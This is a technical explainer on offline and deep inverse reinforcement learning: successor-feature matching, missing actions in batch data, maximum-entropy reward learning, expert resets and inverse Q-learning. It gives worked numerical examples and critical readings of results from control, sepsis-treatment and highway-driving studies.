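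Like a feature expectation, μ(s, a) doesn't depend on the reward weights, and its dot product with those weights gives the policy's Q-function. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) uses this property to improve a policy directly, estimating the successor features from a replay buffer.

### Actions missing from the data

Each record contains s, a and s′, but the next action a′ comes from the policy under evaluation. If the expert never took a′ in a state like s′, no record trains the network's output for that action there.

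The estimate can be badly wrong on the two-state road from the first section, where the expert never leaves the open lane. The only feature is 1 for each step that begins behind the slow car, so the expert's total is 0. Suppose a candidate policy pulls in behind the slow car and stays there. With γ at 0.9, its true total is 9. Its estimated total is the network's output for changing lanes on open road, which never happens in the records. If that output happens to be 0, the target for the recorded step is 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 and the training loss is zero. The candidate then seems to match the expert perfectly, so the algorithm stops and returns it.

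Lee and colleagues stop training the DSFN when its loss on held-out records is low enough. This guards against overfitting, but it would not detect the error here, because the held-out records come from the same expert and have the same gap. Recording more of this expert's driving would not help either.

The DQN has a worse form of the same problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the maximum in the DQN's target ranges over all actions, including those that never occur in the data, which biases the targets upwards. Suppose five actions are each worth 10, the expert took only one of them, and the network's values for the other four are each independently 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability. The largest value is then 12 in 15 cases out of 16. The Bellman equation passes this overestimate back to earlier states. An agent with a simulator would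 try the overrated action, get a lower return than predicted and correct the value.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm can start from any policy, but in the batch setting an arbitrary policy will mostly take actions that don't appear in the records. Lee and colleagues warn that the updates are then heavily biased and the procedure may not converge. Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, call this the "cold-start" problem.

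### A first policy from imitation

Lee and colleagues address this by starting close to the expert. Before the first round, they train a separate network on two tasks at once. The first is to predict the expert's action from the state, and the second is to predict the next state from the state and the action. The two tasks share hidden layers, and the loss is the error on the first task plus 1.4 times the squared error on the second. They call this transition-regularised imitation learning (TRIL).

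The action predictor becomes the first policy, and the shared layers supply the features φ, so nobody has to design them by hand. Because these layers must also help predict the next state, they keep information about how the system changes, which predicting the action alone might not require.

The rest of the method follows Abbeel and Ng's max-margin version. The DSFN evaluates the policy, a quadratic program finds new reward weights, and a DQN trained on the same records finds the next policy. The quadratic program is printed with an error. It minimises the length of w subject to w · μ_j ≤ w · μ_E + 1 for every earlier policy j, so its solution is always w = 0. The intended constraint must be w · μ_E ≥ w · μ_j + 1, which makes the expert outscore each earlier policy by at least 1.

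Starting near the expert protects only the first evaluation, because nothing in the algorithm keeps later policies close to the data. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the loop may diverge, since it gets no corrective feedback from the real environment. They allow at most ten rounds and also stop when accuracy in predicting the expert's actions changes by less than 5 per cent between rounds. The loop usually converged in fewer than five rounds.

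### Tests on control tasks

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on three standard control problems: driving an underpowered car up a hill (Mountain Car), balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and swinging up a two-jointed arm (Acrobot). A DQN with full access to each simulator served as the expert and recorded 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 episodes. The learners had no access to the simulators.

Lee and colleagues compared their method with LSTD-μ and SCIRL. LSTD-μ uses least squares to estimate successor features as a linear function of the input features. SCIRL trains a classifier to predict the expert's actions and uses the classifier's parameters as reward weights, but it also relies on a least-squares estimate. Both started from the same TRIL policy and features. Lee and colleagues report that their method came close to the expert with about a tenth of the data the other two needed, and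 that it matched or beat TRIL alone. They attribute LSTD-μ's poor results to narrow data, which leave its equations with too many solutions.

Jarrett and colleagues later ran the published code and got much worse results. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1, and averaged them over 50 training runs. BeamRider is an Atari game with screen images as input, and LunarLander is a rocket-landing task.

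| Task | Recorded episodes | DSFN method | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1 | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| Acrobot | 15 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| CartPole | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| CartPole | 15 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| LunarLander | 15 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| BeamRider | 15 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

They tested five dataset sizes on each of the four tasks, and plain imitation averaged higher in all twenty cases, though the difference was negligible on CartPole with one episode. Their results are probably a better guide to what someone else would get from the code, although they were promoting a rival method, had less reason to tune this one, and used a different version of CartPole and somewhat different networks. If the imitation policy that starts the loop was about as good as plain imitation, the later rounds must have made it worse.

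### What the sepsis study inferred

The larger test used records of 17,898 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each state has 46 measurements and treatments, such as blood pressure, lab results and ventilation, and each step covers four hours. The action is the dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. There are five dose levels, one for no drug and four for equal-sized groups of non-zero doses. Lee and colleagues held back a fifth of the data and counted how often each policy's preferred dose level matched the one the clinicians gave.

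| Method | Matches clinicians' dose level |
|---|---|
| TRIL alone | 80% |
| TRIL, then DSFN method | 79% |
| TRIL, then LSTD-μ | 39% |
| TRIL, then SCIRL | 36% |
| Imitation without next-state prediction | 29% |
| Random | 20% |

The reward learning did not improve on the policy it started from. Lee and colleagues reply that they did not aim to copy the clinicians, and that a policy trained on the learned reward matches them 79 per cent of the time. Competing methods lost about half of their initial accuracy, so this is an achievement. Without the warm start from TRIL, the method did not converge on this dataset.

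The 79 per cent figure is harder to judge because the paper doesn't report how often the clinicians gave no vasopressors. If they gave none in 60 per cent of the steps, a policy that never gave any would match them 60 per cent of the time.

The learned reward favours a high dose when blood pressure or platelet count is low or heart rate is high, and no drug when blood pressure and platelets are normal. Clinical experts found these patterns sensible. But doctors give vasopressors because blood pressure is low, so any accurate model of their choices would show much the same pattern. The pattern does not show whether a doctor wants to restore blood pressure or is following a protocol.

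The curves also fit poorly with the paper's description of the features. Lee and colleagues write that they can form φ(s, a) by appending an encoding of the action to the state features. A linear reward on such features adds a score for the patient's condition to a fixed score for the dose, so the difference in reward between a high dose and none would be the same for every patient. In the plots, however, the preferred dose depends on the patient. Either the study used a different encoding or the curves for the two doses average over different patients.

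No one knows the clinicians' true reward, so the study could not test the learned one directly. Bica and colleagues could, because they simulated doctors with known preferences. One simulated doctor weighted tumour size at −0.3 and side effects at −0.7, and received an average total reward of −2.72. The DSFN policy received −3.56 and their own method −2.89. They could not compare the DSFN's reward weights with the true ones, because its features come from a network's hidden layers and have no clinical meaning.

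### Other ways to handle missing actions

Bica and colleagues train a separate model to predict what would have happened to a patient under a treatment that the doctor didn't choose, and the successor-feature update uses this prediction as the next state. The learner can then start from any policy. On records of 6,631 intensive-care patients, the method matched doctors' decisions about antibiotics 83.4 per cent of the time, compared with 73.5 per cent for the DSFN. But the model relies on the assumptions that every treatment had some chance of being chosen at every step, and that the records include everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. A driver who never changes lanes violates the first assumption, so the approach doesn't help with actions that are missing from the data, though it does help with rare ones.

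More recent methods often assume that unrecorded actions are bad. Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, trains the Q-network inside the reward-learning loop with an extra penalty for each recorded step:

α · [ log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The sum runs over all actions a′, a is the recorded action, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With two actions both valued at 0, the bracketed term is 0.69. Lowering the unrecorded action's value to −2 reduces the term to 0.13, so training lowers that value unless fitting the Bellman equation raises it again. The penalty would stop the DQN from choosing an unrecorded lane change just because its value was overestimated. However, a low value may then show only that an action was rare.

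With a single demonstration, Park's method beat the three methods it was compared with on three of four simulated robots. The comparison did not include the DSFN, and the test policies were trained in the live simulator, so only the reward learning was offline. Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also use pessimistic values in the inner loop but keep the rollouts. They argue that fully offline imitation always suffers from compounding errors, where a small mistake takes the learner to a state the expert never visited, making another mistake more likely.

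Pessimism keeps the learner away from unknown actions but doesn't show which of them are good. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists incomplete coverage as a limitation, especially when good actions are rare or absent in the data. Another option is to collect more varied data. An expert's demonstrations cover only a narrow part of what a robot may encounter, so *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) adds other demonstrations of unknown quality.

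Jarrett and colleagues avoid evaluating the learner's policy. They train a network to imitate the expert's actions and use the same outputs to model which states the expert visits. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, put a policy trained this way into a classroom tutoring system. Students who used it scored higher on the final test than those with a standard version of the tutor. After adjusting for earlier scores, they also outscored students with a conservative Q-learning policy trained on far more data. This is stronger evidence than matching recorded actions, because real students used the policy. But the trial tested only the policy, which the method learns directly, without first recovering a reward. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) does recover a reward offline, with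 no inner loop.

Anyone who still evaluates policies from a fixed dataset can at least check the data for gaps first. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends measuring how far a policy's actions are from the nearest actions in the data, preferably comparing only actions taken in similar states. In the tailgating example, this check would reveal a problem that the training loss does not show, because the records contain no lane change on open road.

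## Learning a neural-network reward, and how fully to solve each inner problem

A neural network can express preferences that depend on combinations of features, which a linear reward cannot. The network takes the state and action as input and returns a reward r(s, a; θ), where θ are the network's weights. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm compares feature expectations, but a reward network has no fixed list of features to compare. The usual alternative is to choose the θ that makes the demonstrations most probable, which requires a model of how the expert's behaviour depends on the reward.

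### The maximum-entropy model

Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed such a model in 2008. In it, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(total reward), so a drive with one more point of reward than another is about 2.7 times as likely, and two drives with equal reward are equally likely. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* presents this distribution as the one with the highest entropy among all distributions over trajectories that match the expert's feature expectations. Entropy measures randomness, and is 0 for a certain outcome and 0.69 for a fair coin toss. Choosing the most random distribution that fits avoids adding assumptions that the data don't support.

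A driver chooses actions one at a time and cannot choose how the traffic reacts. The version for uncertain environments therefore adds the entropy of the policy's choice to the reward at each step. The best policy then satisfies three equations:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ V(s′) ]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over the actions a

π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

Q is the soft Q-function and V the soft value. The ordinary Bellman equation changes only in that the log of a sum of exponentials replaces the maximum. If two actions have Q-values of 10 and 0, the soft value is barely above 10. If both have Q-values of 10, it is 10.69, because the agent also receives a bonus for the entropy of choosing between them at random. Value iteration still converges, and each sweep multiplies the remaining error by at most γ.

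On the two-state road from the first section, the soft values are 13.4 for the open lane and 12.4 for the blocked one, compared with 10 and 9 without the entropy bonus. The better action in each state is still worth 0.9 more than the other, so the driver picks it 71 per cent of the time.

### The likelihood gradient

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, derive the rule for improving θ. They start from the discounted log-probability of the expert's actions:

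L(θ) = E_expert[ Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

By the equations above, log π is Q − V, which equals r plus the discounted soft value of the next state minus the soft value of the present one. Along a trajectory the soft values cancel in pairs, as the added terms did in reward shaping, and only the starting state's value remains:

L(θ) = E_expert[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ) ] − E[ V(s₀) ]

Raising the reward of everything the expert did increases L, but raising the reward of other attractive options increases V(s₀) and so reduces L. The derivative of V is the average of the derivatives of Q, weighted by the policy's own action probabilities. Each Q contains one reward and the next soft value, so unrolling the equation step by step collects reward gradients along the learner's own trajectory:

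∇L(θ) = E_expert[ Σ γᵗ ∇r(sₜ, aₜ; θ) ] − E_learner[ Σ γᵗ ∇r(sₜ, aₜ; θ) ]

Here the learner follows the soft-optimal policy for the current reward. Each update raises the reward for what the expert does more often than the learner and lowers it for what the learner does more often than the expert.

Let θ be the reward for a step on open road, currently 1. An expert who starts there and never leaves collects 10 discounted steps of open road, while the soft learner collects 7.4. The gradient is the difference, 2.6, so θ rises. With this expert, θ would keep rising forever, because no finite reward makes the soft learner stay on open road all the time. In practice, a penalty on large weights has to stop it. If the expert picked the better action only 86 per cent of the time, θ would settle at 2.

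When the reward is linear, ∇r is the feature vector, and the gradient is the expert's feature expectation minus the learner's. The projection algorithm uses almost the same difference as its reward weights, so the weights shrink to zero as the match improves. The gradient method instead uses the difference to update the weights, which stop changing once it reaches zero. Zeng and colleagues prove that with a linear reward, any point where the gradient vanishes is a global optimum. There is no such guarantee for a neural network, and training may stop at a local optimum that isn't global.

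### A deep reward with a table-based solver

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural reward in this way. In each round, the network computes a reward for every state, and soft value iteration finds the policy for that reward. The program then follows the policy forward from the starting state to calculate the learner's expected number of visits to each state, and subtracts these counts from the expert's. Backpropagation, which calculates how each weight affects the network's output, turns the differences into weight changes. If the expert visits a state three times per drive and the learner visits it once, the difference of 2 determines how strongly that state pushes the weights towards giving it a higher reward.

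One of their test problems, Binaryworld, shows why the network helps. Every cell of a grid is red or blue at random. A cell's reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells in the block around it are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. A linear reward has to add a fixed amount for each blue cell, so it cannot peak at four and drop at five. The demonstrations included 30 per cent random actions. Wulfmeier and colleagues measured how much true reward the learner lost by following the recovered one. The learner lost much less with the neural reward than with a linear reward or one based on Gaussian processes, a statistical method that assumes similar inputs have similar outputs. The neural reward also did better on new random grids. On an easier problem with a smoother reward, the Gaussian-process method needed fewer demonstrations.

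The word "deep" in the paper's title refers only to the reward. Wulfmeier and colleagues recommend the method for large state spaces. The reward network stays the same size as the number of states grows, but the solver and the visit-count calculation both sweep through every state and need the transition probabilities. This was feasible for the 1,024 states of the easier problem's grid, but the 2^52 sensor states of the 2016 driving task would be far too many.

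### Sampling instead of listing

You, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Advanced planning for autonomous vehicles using reinforcement learning*, removed the need for known transition probabilities. In their highway simulator, the state records which cells around the car other vehicles occupy, whether the car is beside the road's edge, and whether the road is straight or bends left or right. There are 960 states, with five actions in each. The inner solver is ordinary table-based Q-learning rather than a DQN, despite the phrase "deep inverse reinforcement learning" in the full title, and the neural network supplies only the reward. While the Q-learner drives, the program counts how often each action leads to each next state and uses these frequencies as estimated transition probabilities.

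The estimates weren't good enough for long predictions. You et al. recorded 500 demonstrations from an overtaking policy and 500 from a tailgating policy, each 1,500 steps long. Training on whole demonstrations didn't converge. After they cut the recordings into five-step pieces, training converged in one to three hours and reproduced at least 99 per cent of the expert's policy. One-step pieces did equally well in an hour. With one-step pieces, the gradient doesn't need transition probabilities, because the update only compares how often the expert and the learner choose each action in each state.

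However, one-step pieces change what the reward means. A driver who considers a single step chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(r), so fitting r is the same as training a classifier to predict the expert's action. If the expert brakes now to overtake later, the classifier gives braking itself a high score. You et al. take the learner's frequencies from a Q-learner that looks ahead, so their update is no longer the gradient of the likelihood they started from. They wrote both experts' rewards by hand and could have compared them with the learned ones, but they report only how well the policies agree.

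A table of 960 states still requires listing every state. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, had already avoided such a list on robot arms with continuous positions and speeds. They learned a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed. The trajectory formula is difficult to compute because the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 is a sum of exp(reward) over every possible trajectory. Finn and colleagues estimated this constant from a sample of trajectories, weighting each one by exp(reward) divided by the probability that the sampler would produce it. Suppose two routes are equally good but the sampler takes one of them 80 per cent of the time. In ten typical drives, the eight on the common route have a relative weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 each and the two on the rare route have 1/0.2 = 5 each, so each route counts for 10 in total.

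This correction is useless if the sampler almost never finds a good trajectory. Finn and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning on the current cost to improve the sampler. In each round of their simulated tests, they collected five trajectories, updated the cost network on everything sampled so far, and took one limited step to improve the sampling policy. They derived this policy from simple models of the robot's motion, fitted around recent samples, rather than from a Q-network.

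They also tested the method on a real robot, with 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task. The table gives the success rates. For the last column, they kept the learned cost function and used it to train a new policy with the dish rack or cup in a new position.

| Task | Earlier sampling method | Policy trained together with the cost | New policy trained on the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a dish in a rack | 0% | 100% | 100% |
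| Pouring almonds into a cup | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

Pouring never succeeded with a linear cost, which supports using a network. But the drop from 84.7 to 34 per cent is a problem for anyone who wants the reward itself. Finn and colleagues explain that the learned costs for complex skills tend to fit the demonstrations only locally, and they note that one can keep the policy and discard the cost.

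### Updating the reward before the solver has finished

The likelihood gradient requires the learner's average under the best policy for the current reward. Wulfmeier and colleagues solve for that policy fully before each update. Finn and colleagues update after a partial solve, which takes much less computation, but the average then comes from a policy that is still adapting to earlier rewards. If the reward changes faster than the policy can adapt, the gradient can point in the wrong direction.

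Zeng and colleagues take this to its limit, with one policy update per reward update. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the soft Q-function of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Make the new policy's action probabilities proportional to exp(Q).
3. Draw one trajectory from the expert's data and record one from the new policy.
4. Change θ by a step size α times the difference between their summed reward gradients.

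With a fixed reward, each policy update multiplies the error in the soft Q-function by at most γ. Each reward update adds error in proportion to its size. If it adds at most δ and γ is 0.9, the error cannot settle above δ/(1 − 0.9) = 10δ. Small reward steps, or an explicit limit on each change in the reward, therefore keep the policy close to the soft-optimal policy for the current reward.

Zeng and colleagues set the step size to α = α₀/K^σ, where K is the total number of rounds planned and σ lies between 0 and 1. The step size stays constant during a run, but longer runs use smaller steps. With σ = ½, a run of 10,000 rounds uses α₀/100 and a run of 40,000 uses α₀/200. A larger σ would keep the policy closer to the optimum but slow down reward learning. With σ = ½, the bounds on the average policy error and the average squared gradient both fall in proportion to 1/√K, so quadrupling the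 number of rounds halves them.

The proof assumes that step 1 is exact for every state and action. This is easier than finding the best policy, but still impossible in a large state space. The experiments replace steps 1 and 2 with soft actor-critic, a method that trains a policy network and a soft Q-network from a replay buffer. Both networks continue from the previous round and train for ten episodes before each reward update. The theorem doesn't cover this version. The theorem also requires the reward's gradient to change smoothly with θ, which the reward networks in the experiments don't satisfy because they are built from units whose gradient jumps.

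The practical version still works well. With one demonstration on each of five simulated robots, it reached 84 to 101 per cent of the expert's score, counting the better of two forms of reward, while the closest rival reached 77 to 98 per cent. The learned reward also partly transferred to a changed robot. Zeng and colleagues learned a reward on a four-legged robot, disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy on that reward. The policy scored 188, compared with 320 for one trained on the true reward. They report final scores but not running times, so the experiments don't show how much computation the single update saves over a full solve.

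### Matching the expert under each reward

Solving each inner problem fully also does more than imitation requires. In the three-lane example, the first reward weights were (3, 2). The expert's driving earns 13 under them, but the solver found the left-lane policy, which earns 15 and looks less like the expert. Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that it is enough for the learner to match the expert's score under each round's reward, on average over the rounds. If the outer loop also chooses rewards that, in the long run, separate the expert from the learner as well as the best single reward would, the mixture of the learner's policies does nearly as well as the expert under the true reward. The theorem covers only the policies, so the rewards chosen along the way may look nothing like the true one.

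This makes the inner problem easier because the demonstrations already show where to find behaviour that good. Swamy and colleagues use states from the demonstrations as starting points. One of their algorithms picks a random moment in a demonstration, puts the learner in the expert's state at that moment, tries a random action and then follows the current policy to the end. The learner finds out which actions work best in states the expert visits, without having to find its way there first.

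In theory, expert resets greatly reduce the number of interactions needed. The worst-case number grows exponentially with the number of steps without resets, as the first section explained, but with them the number per round grows with the cube of the number of steps, apart from a logarithmic factor. Going from 20 steps to 40 multiplies the cube by 8, but on a road that branches three ways at each step, it multiplies the number of possible routes by 3.5 billion.

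The drawback is that resets can hide early mistakes. Suppose a drive has 100 steps, and the learner has a 10 per cent chance of making an error on the first step that loses it 1 point on every later step. The expected loss is about 10 points per drive. But only one practice run in 100 starts from the first step, so the average training error is 0.001 per step. In general, the loss can grow with the square of the drive's length. Swamy and colleagues' practical method, FILTER, limits this problem by starting some practice runs from expert states and the rest from the usual start. It learned faster than a strong standard method on four of five simulated tasks, though they report only learning curves and don't say how many times faster it was. Resetting half of the time worked better than always resetting on walking tasks, but always resetting worked best in mazes.

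FILTER needs an environment that can start from any state. Most simulators can do this, but a real car can't start in the middle of overtaking at full speed. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) describes a substitute in which a policy trained to copy the expert acts for a while before the learner takes over. The benefit depends on how well that policy performs. On a simulated humanoid, where it performed poorly, there was no visible benefit.

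### Mixing expert data into the learner's training

HyPE, a method by Ren and colleagues, avoids resets by putting equal numbers of the expert's and the learner's transitions in the learner's replay buffer, with rewards computed from the current estimate. If a reward lies at the end of the expert's route, Bellman updates on the expert's transitions pass its value back to the start, so the learner can head toward the reward before ever reaching it. HyPE needs only an ordinary environment with a fixed starting point.

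Its guarantee is weaker. The gap to the expert shrinks with the square root of the number of inner steps, but only under strong assumptions about the environment and the Q-function. One is that the network can represent the exact result of a Bellman update on any function it can represent, which is hard to verify for a DQN. Without such assumptions, expert data may not prevent a long search. Wu and colleagues point out that a learner may still try every wrong path, even when all of them have low reward, because it doesn't know their Q-values are low until it tries them.

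A second method, HyPER, learns a model of the environment from both sets of data and resets the learner to expert states inside the model. The real environment is then needed only to collect data from the current policy, but errors in the model add to the gap.

On simulated walking robots with 64 demonstrations, both hybrid methods approached the expert's score in fewer steps than FILTER and the other methods tested, and their advantage grew with the difficulty of the task. HyPER ran for 150,000 steps in the environment, while the others ran for a million. HyPER doesn't necessarily save computing time, though, because it also has to train its model and then train a policy inside it.

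In a harder test, a four-legged robot had to cross a large maze. FILTER and the other reward-learning methods from earlier work scored zero. HyPE scored higher but still did worse than plain imitation, which it beat only with resets in the real environment. HyPER beat plain imitation without real resets, and needed about a tenth as much interaction to match it as HyPE with resets did.

FILTER's score of zero seems to contradict the 2023 paper, which reported record scores on these mazes. Ren and colleagues, who include the 2023 paper's lead author, explain that its best maze runs also mixed expert data into training, although the 2023 paper doesn't say so. Those scores are therefore not evidence that resets alone are enough in a maze.

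## Recovering the reward from a Q-function instead of solving inner problems

The methods so far start from a guess at the reward and compute the policy or Q-function that goes with it, which is the expensive direction. The Bellman equation also works the other way round. Given a Q-function, the reward is whatever remains after subtracting the discounted value of the next state:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[ V(s′) ]

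On the two-state road, the true reward is 1 for each step that begins on open road. Staying in the open lane has a Q-value of 10 and leads to a state worth 10, so its reward is 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. Changing lanes there has a Q-value of 9.1 and leads to a state worth 9, so its reward is 9.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 1. Each reward takes one subtraction, while computing the Q-values took about 44 sweeps of value iteration.

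A program that can get a Q-function from the demonstrations has no inner problems to solve. Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, calculate the Q-function from how often the expert takes each action. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, fit the Q-function directly to the demonstrations with a single objective.

### From action frequencies to rewards

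Kalweit and colleagues assume that the expert picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q*), a Boltzmann distribution, where Q* is the ordinary optimal Q-function. This expert sometimes errs but values each action as if every later choice will be optimal. The maximum-entropy model uses the soft Q-function instead, so its expert expects to keep choosing partly at random and counts that randomness as a benefit.

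Taking logarithms turns the assumption into a statement about any two actions a and b in the same state:

Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, b) = log π(a | s) − log π(b | s)

Each Q-value is a reward plus a discounted next value. Let η(s, a) stand for log π(a | s) minus the discounted value of the state that a leads to. Averaging over all the other actions b then gives one linear equation per action:

r(s, a) = η(s, a) + average over b of [ r(s, b) − η(s, b) ]

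The algorithm, called inverse action-value iteration, starts at the states where the task ends. No states follow them, so η contains only log-probabilities. The algorithm solves the equations there, computes the Q-values, and then moves back to the preceding states. In a task without loops, it visits each state once. On a road where the car can return to an earlier state, it repeats the sweep until the values stop changing, which takes about as much computation as solving one inner problem.

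Suppose a state has two actions, both of which end the task, and the expert takes the first 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent. The log-probabilities are −0.223 and −1.609, so the first action's equation sets its reward 1.386 (log 4) higher than the second's. The second action's equation gives the same condition. Rewards of 1.386 and 0 satisfy it, and so do 101.386 and 100. A least-squares solver returns the solution with the smallest norm, 0.693 and −0.693.

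The same happens with any number of actions. Kalweit and colleagues prove in an appendix that the n equations for a state have rank n − 1, so one of them follows from the rest. They use this to show that a solution exists, and suggest finding it with least squares. But the lower rank also means the solution is never unique, because adding a constant to every reward in a state leaves the equations satisfied. The claim in their main text that the method can recover the true reward in closed form is therefore too strong.

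On the two-state road, the missing constants change the values of the states. Suppose the driver picks the better action 71 per cent of the time, as this model predicts for the true reward, and the algorithm takes the least-squares solution in each state. It then assigns a reward of 0.45 to staying in the open lane and to leaving the blocked one, and −0.45 to the two mistakes. These rewards reproduce the driver's behaviour exactly, but they give both states a value of 4.5, when the true values are 10 and 9. Someone with the recovered reward would therefore not care whether a trip began on open road or behind a slow car.

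This is the ambiguity from the first section, which Cao, Cohen and Szpruch describe in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) as an arbitrary choice of value function. Setting the values to 10 and 9 recovers the true reward, but the least-squares solver in effect sets them to 4.5 and 4.5.

Kalweit and colleagues point out that their assumption restricts the Q-functions, not the experts. Any set of nonzero action frequencies is a Boltzmann distribution over some Q-function, so the method can find a reward that fits any expert. This makes the method widely applicable, but a perfect fit is not evidence that the expert was pursuing a goal, because the method would also find a reward function for a driver who changed lanes at random.

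If the expert never takes an action, that action's log-probability is minus infinity, so Kalweit and colleagues add a small number ε to the probability. The reward then depends on the choice of ε. The gap in Q-values between an action the expert always takes and one the expert never takes is 6.9 if ε is one thousandth and 13.8 if it is one millionth.

### Learning the missing terms from transitions

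Computing η requires the next state's value for every action, but a recorded transition shows the outcome of only one. Kalweit and colleagues avoid the need for transition probabilities by learning a second function, the shifted Q-function, which leaves out the immediate reward:

Q_sh(s, a) = γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Each recorded step moves Q_sh(s, a) part of the way towards γ times the best value in the next state. Inverse Q-learning, the table-based version, estimates the probabilities from counts of the expert's actions. It also adjusts the rewards gradually, each time changing only the reward of the action just taken, so in the 80/20 example the common action's reward is updated four times as often. If both rewards start at zero and the probabilities are already accurate, the rewards end near 1.11 and −0.28. The difference is still 1.386, but the order of the updates has fixed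 the constant.

Deep inverse Q-learning replaces the tables with four networks: Q, Q_sh, a reward network r, and a classifier that predicts the expert's action from the state. The first three also have target networks, marked below with a minus sign. One training step uses a batch of transitions from a replay buffer:

1. Train Q_sh(s, a) towards γ · max over a′ of Q⁻(s′, a′).
2. Train the classifier to predict the recorded action a.
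3. For every action b in state s, compute η(s, b) as the log of the classifier's probability minus Q_sh⁻(s, b).
4. Train r(s, a) towards η(s, a) plus the average of r⁻(s, b) − η(s, b) over the other actions.
5. Train Q(s, a) towards r⁻(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of Q⁻(s′, a′).
6. Move each target network a small fraction of the way towards its main network.

This needs no simulator, but step 4 relies on Q_sh and r for actions that may be missing from the data. This is the usual problem in the batch setting. Kalweit and colleagues clip the log-probabilities and skip the update for actions with a predicted probability below a small threshold. These measures keep extreme numbers out of the targets but add no information about the missing actions.

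If all four networks fit their targets exactly, choosing actions in proportion to exp(Q) reproduces the classifier's probabilities. The method then imitates the expert no better than the classifier alone, which is trained with supervision to copy the expert's actions. But the method also recovers a reward, which someone can use to train a new policy under different rules.

### The Objectworld test

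Objectworld is a standard test problem for inverse reinforcement learning. In this version, 50 coloured objects lie on a 32-by-32 grid, and the features of a cell describe its distance to the nearest object of each colour. The agent moves in one of four directions or stays put, with a 30 per cent chance of going in a random direction instead. Kalweit and colleagues used 1.7 million transitions whose action probabilities exactly matched those their model assumes. They measured the expected value difference, the true reward an agent loses by following the policy that fits the recovered reward.

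| Method | Expected value difference | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse action-value iteration | 0.09 | 1.77 minutes |
| Inverse Q-learning, table-based | 1.47 | 21.06 minutes |
| Maximum entropy | 11.58 | 8.08 hours |
| Maximum entropy, one inner step | 4.33 | 12.2 hours |

Inverse action-value iteration was about 270 times faster than maximum entropy, which strongly supports dropping the inner loop. The last row shows results for a shortcut like Zeng and colleagues' single policy update per round. Each round was much faster, but the method needed so many more rounds that the total time rose by half. This is a useful warning, although it comes from one small grid and a different algorithm.

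The losses are weaker evidence. With 1,024 states, the dataset has about 1,660 transitions per state, enough to estimate the expert's action frequencies very accurately. Inverse action-value iteration reproduces those frequencies by construction, so its loss must be close to zero whatever constants it adds to the rewards. The comparison doesn't include a plain table of frequencies, which would probably have scored about as well. The maximum-entropy method was also at a disadvantage, since Kalweit and colleagues list it as limited to linear rewards.

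They repeated the test with an expert who always takes the best action, which breaks their model's assumption about how the expert behaves. Both of their table-based methods lost 0.22 and maximum entropy lost 2.8, so the methods' advantage doesn't depend on that assumption.

With less data, Wulfmeier and colleagues' neural-network version of maximum entropy did better than the new methods. It generalised very well with 8 to 256 demonstrations of eight steps each. The new methods overtook it only beyond 256, when the data contained more than two steps per state on average. In a large state space, most states have no recorded steps.

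The deep version is meant for that case, but in Objectworld, to keep the comparison fair, Kalweit and colleagues gave it the true action probabilities and used networks only for the Q-values and rewards. The experiment leaves out the classifier that would normally estimate those probabilities, and in a large state space everything else depends on how well that classifier generalises.

### Changing lanes under a new rule

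Kalweit and colleagues tested the complete deep method in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. The expert was a Q-network trained on 500,000 samples with a handwritten reward for driving smoothly at close to 20 metres per second. Its actions were to keep its lane, move left or move right on a three-lane highway, while separate controllers handled speed and collision avoidance. The researchers wanted the same driving style under a German traffic rule that the expert had never followed, which requires drivers to keep right when there is a gap of at least 20 seconds.

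To do this, they train one more Q-network on the learned reward. Its target takes the maximum only over the actions that the rules allow in the next state:

r(s, a) + γ · max over allowed a′ of Q_C(s′, a′)

Someone could also take the expert's Q-function and exclude the forbidden actions at each step. But those Q-values assume that the car can break the rule later, so the car might move into a position that is good only if it can stay in the left lane. Retraining removes this error, and it requires a reward.

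The car was trained on 50,000 expert samples. In 260 traffic scenarios with between 30 and 90 vehicles on the road, it broke no rules and drove only slightly slower than the expert. It broke no rules partly because it can choose only from allowed actions. Its speed is more informative, since a car could also obey the rules by staying behind a slow truck. The car still drove well when trained on only 1,000 samples, about half an hour of driving.

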